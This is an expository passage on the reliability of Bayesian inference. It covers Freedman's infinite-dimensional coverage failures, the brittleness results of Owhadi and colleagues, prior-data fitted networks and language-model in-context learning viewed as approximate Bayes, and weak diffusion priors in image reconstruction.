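Large models cause a further difficulty even when the posterior converges at a good rate. Freedman's *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters* (1999) analyses an unknown sequence β₁, β₂, … whose squares have a finite sum. Each observation is the whole sequence plus independent standard normal error in every coordinate, so the average of n observations has error variance 1/n in each coordinate. Under the prior, the βᵢ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1/i².

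The posterior mean of βᵢ is n/(n + i²) times the measured average. With 10,000 observations, the data have a weight of 99% for the 10th coordinate, 50% for the 100th and 1% for the 1,000th. The data outweigh the prior only for about the first √n coordinates. Freedman concludes that in models with finitely many parameters, the prior also fades only if n is large relative to the number of parameters. In a variant that he credits to Iain Johnstone, there are n parameters, each with prior variance 1/n, and the data and the prior have equal weight at every n.

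The posterior mean still converges to the true sequence β, whatever it is, but the credible sets are unreliable. After 10,000 observations, the Bayesian expects the squared distance T between β and its posterior mean to be about 0.0157, with a standard deviation of 0.00125. For a fixed β, some of this uncertainty is bias, because the prior pulls the estimates towards zero and repeated sampling does not average this out. T then has only 7/8 of the variance that the Bayesian computes, and its centre is shifted by an amount that depends on β and the number of observations.

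For a typical β, the shift is about a third of the Bayesian's standard deviation. By the large-sample approximation, the ball around the posterior mean with 95% posterior probability contains β about 92% of the time if the shift is one standard deviation above its average over the prior, and 84% of the time if it is two. Freedman proves that, for almost every β under the prior, the shift exceeds any given multiple of the Bayesian's standard deviation at infinitely many sample sizes. At those rare sample sizes, the coverage can be arbitrarily close to zero, although its average over the prior is always 95%.

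The failure depends on the prior and on which coordinates are considered. If the prior variances fall exponentially, the shift becomes negligible and coverage converges in probability to its nominal level. Even with the original prior, the posterior for the first ten coordinates behaves as the Bernstein–von Mises theorem predicts. Freedman advises anyone who wants to know the coverage in a large model to calculate it directly, because even Bayesians cannot rely on their credible sets unless they are convinced of the fine details of their priors.

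The rate of convergence for most β also depends on whether "most" is defined by prior probability or by topology. For almost every β under the prior, the squared error shrinks like 1/√n. For every β outside a meagre set, the expected squared error shrinks more slowly than any chosen rate along some sequence of sample sizes. Along another sequence, the expected squared error for the same β is half as large as for a β typical of the prior.

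### Brittleness

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) gives conditions under which, with a finite sample, arbitrarily small changes to the prior and the model can change a posterior value by any amount.

Suppose, for example, that the data are normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean, the prior for the mean is standard normal, and 100 observations lie around 0. Take an interval of width one millionth around the first observation, and set the density to zero there under every hypothesis whose mean is below 10. After rescaling, each distribution has changed by less than 4 × 10⁻⁷ in total variation. But now only hypotheses with means above 10 give the first observation positive density, so the posterior gives them probability 1, however badly they fit the other 99.

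Bayesian inference can also be brittle when an analyst specifies only some features of the prior. Suppose the unknown distribution lies on the interval from 0 to 1, and the analyst specifies only that its mean has a uniform prior. One observation falls within a millionth of 0.5. Under one prior that fits this specification, only distributions with means above 0.99 give that region any probability, so the posterior mean is above 0.99. Under a mirror-image prior, it is below 0.01. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) proves that, under mild conditions, the posterior values across a class of priors that share specified features can reach the extremes the model allows, regardless of the prior values.

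The main reply is that these constructions use the data to choose the altered model. If someone fixes the altered model before seeing the data, the data are unlikely to fall where it differs from the original. Suppose the alteration changes each hypothesis by at most ε in total variation. When data come from the original model with a parameter drawn from the prior, the expected total variation distance between the two posteriors is at most 2nε. In the normal-mean example, this bound is less than 0.0001. The bound holds only on average over the prior, and it becomes useless once n approaches 1/ε. Freedman's 1965 theorem, which shows that there are inconsistent priors arbitrarily close to every prior, concerns what happens as n goes to infinity.

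One can also object to total variation as the measure of a small change, because it allows a density to drop to zero where an observation lies. If no density changes by more than 0.1% at any point, the posterior odds between two hypotheses after 100 observations change by a factor of at most 1.22. This rules out brittleness at that sample size, but an analyst who is unsure of the model rarely knows its densities to within 0.1% everywhere.

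*Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* remarks that the effect does not seem to be due mainly to the Bayesian method. Maximum likelihood would also give a mean above 10 in the altered normal model, though the average of the observations would not change.

Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict. If all hypotheses gave the data nearly the same probability, no small change could overturn the posterior, but the Bayesian would learn almost nothing from the data. They suggest that Bayesian inference lacks a stability condition like the one that limits the step size when a computer solves a differential equation. Their results give good reason to distrust a posterior when the analyst has thought about only a few features of the prior. They do not show that posteriors from a fully specified model usually go wrong, because a harmful change has to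 match the data very closely.

### Networks trained to forecast from small samples

Prior-data fitted networks are neural networks that produce forecasts from small data sets without computing a posterior. Developers draw many artificial data sets from a prior and train the network to predict a held-out observation in each. TabPFN is one such network for tables of data. The training penalty is log loss, which is lowest on average for the exact predictive distribution, so a perfectly trained network would output that distribution.

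Doob's theorem would apply to such a network for almost every truth under the training prior. A real network has some excess loss κ, which equals the KL divergence from the exact forecast to the network's forecast, averaged over the prior. If a particular truth has prior probability w, this average allows an expected divergence of up to κ/w when that truth generates the data. With κ = 0.001 nats and w = 1/1,000, the limit is 1 nat, so a network can perform well on average and still forecast poorly on an unusual data set. Training also covers samples only up to some maximum size, so it cannot guarantee convergence beyond that size.

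Thomas Nagler therefore studied these networks in 2023 as fixed forecasting rules, without assuming that they follow Bayes' rule. The random part of a forecast's error vanishes if each observation has less and less influence as the data set grows. The systematic part vanishes only if the forecast comes to depend on observations similar to the case being predicted. Nagler found that the networks' transformer design ensures the first property but not the second. The consistency theorems cover only the exact Bayesian forecasts that the networks approximate, so a guarantee for large data sets has to come from the networks' design.

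Researchers have also described language models as approximate Bayesians when they learn from examples in a prompt. Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested this idea in 2024 by checking whether the models' forecasts are martingales, as a Bayesian's are when the order of the examples carries no information. The models they tested violated this condition, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more examples as a Bayesian's would.

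Doob's proof depends on the martingale property, so it gives no guarantee for these models. Passing the test would not have been enough either, since a rule that always gives heads a probability of one half passes it. The log(1/w) bound on total log loss cannot be applied, because nobody can determine a suitable w from a trained language model. The model's accuracy on a new task therefore has to be tested.

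### When a poor prior does little harm

In *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study image reconstruction, where the data are a damaged or incomplete picture. The prior is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image step by step. They call a prior weak if it uses very few steps, which makes its images blurry, or if it was trained on images of a different kind of subject from the one being reconstructed.

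In one test, a three-step model trained on bedrooms restored pictures of faces in which a large share of the pixels had been hidden. Its average score for pixel accuracy was 32.8 decibels, where higher is better. A three-step model trained on faces scored 33.8 with the same method, which corresponds to about a fifth less squared error. A standard method with a 1,000-step face model scored 32.0, although it did slightly better on a measure of visual similarity. That method also processes the data differently, so the comparison between the two three-step models is better evidence about the prior.

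To explain the result, Jia and colleagues begin with posterior consistency. In a simulation with i.i.d. data, two very different priors led to posteriors around the same true signal. Jia and colleagues cite an informal version of Schwartz's theorem that requires only positive prior mass in every neighbourhood of the truth. This condition is enough for a finite-dimensional signal that the data can identify, but in general the theorem requires positive prior mass in every KL neighbourhood of the truth.

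A photograph is a single observation with dependent pixels, so the i.i.d. theorem does not cover it. Jia and colleagues therefore prove a separate bound that holds at a fixed size. They model the prior as a mixture of M candidate images, each with some normal variation around it, and assume that no candidate has more than C times the weight of another. Let m be the number of measurements, and suppose the best-fitting candidate beats every other by at least δ nats per measurement. Then

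posterior probability of all the other candidates ≤ CM e^(−δm).

The calculation is the same as for the coin, with measurements in place of tosses and log(CM) as the handicap. Suppose there are a million equally weighted candidates and δ is 0.01. An image with 70% of its pixels hidden still provides about 60,000 measurements, and the bound is below 10⁻²⁵⁰. If the task is instead to enlarge a tiny picture 16-fold in each direction, there are only 768 measurements, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

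The theorem has several limitations. Its two priors share the same list of candidates and differ only in their weights, so for the theorem to apply, a bedroom model would already need faces on its list, with weights not too far below those of bedrooms. To support the assumption about δ, Jia and colleagues compared masked photographs with the other images in the same data set and found large gaps. But a realistic prior also contains slightly altered versions of the same photograph, and for those the gap can be tiny. The theorem also concerns the candidate that fits best, which may not be the true image if the list is poor.

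Their other explanation is that weak priors contain more useful information than one would expect from their blurry samples. Neighbouring pixels have a correlation of about 0.96 to 0.98 in images from both the bedroom and the face models, and the correlation falls with distance in nearly the same way in both. When the visible pixels are scattered across the picture, this local structure helps fill the gaps between them. In terms of contraction rates, the bedroom model may give more prior mass to images near the true face than one would expect from a model trained on bedrooms.

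This explanation depends on the pixels being scattered. When Jia and colleagues instead hid one large square of a church picture, the three-step face model filled it with something like a face. The visible pixels hardly constrain what belongs inside the square, so measuring them more precisely would not have corrected the error.
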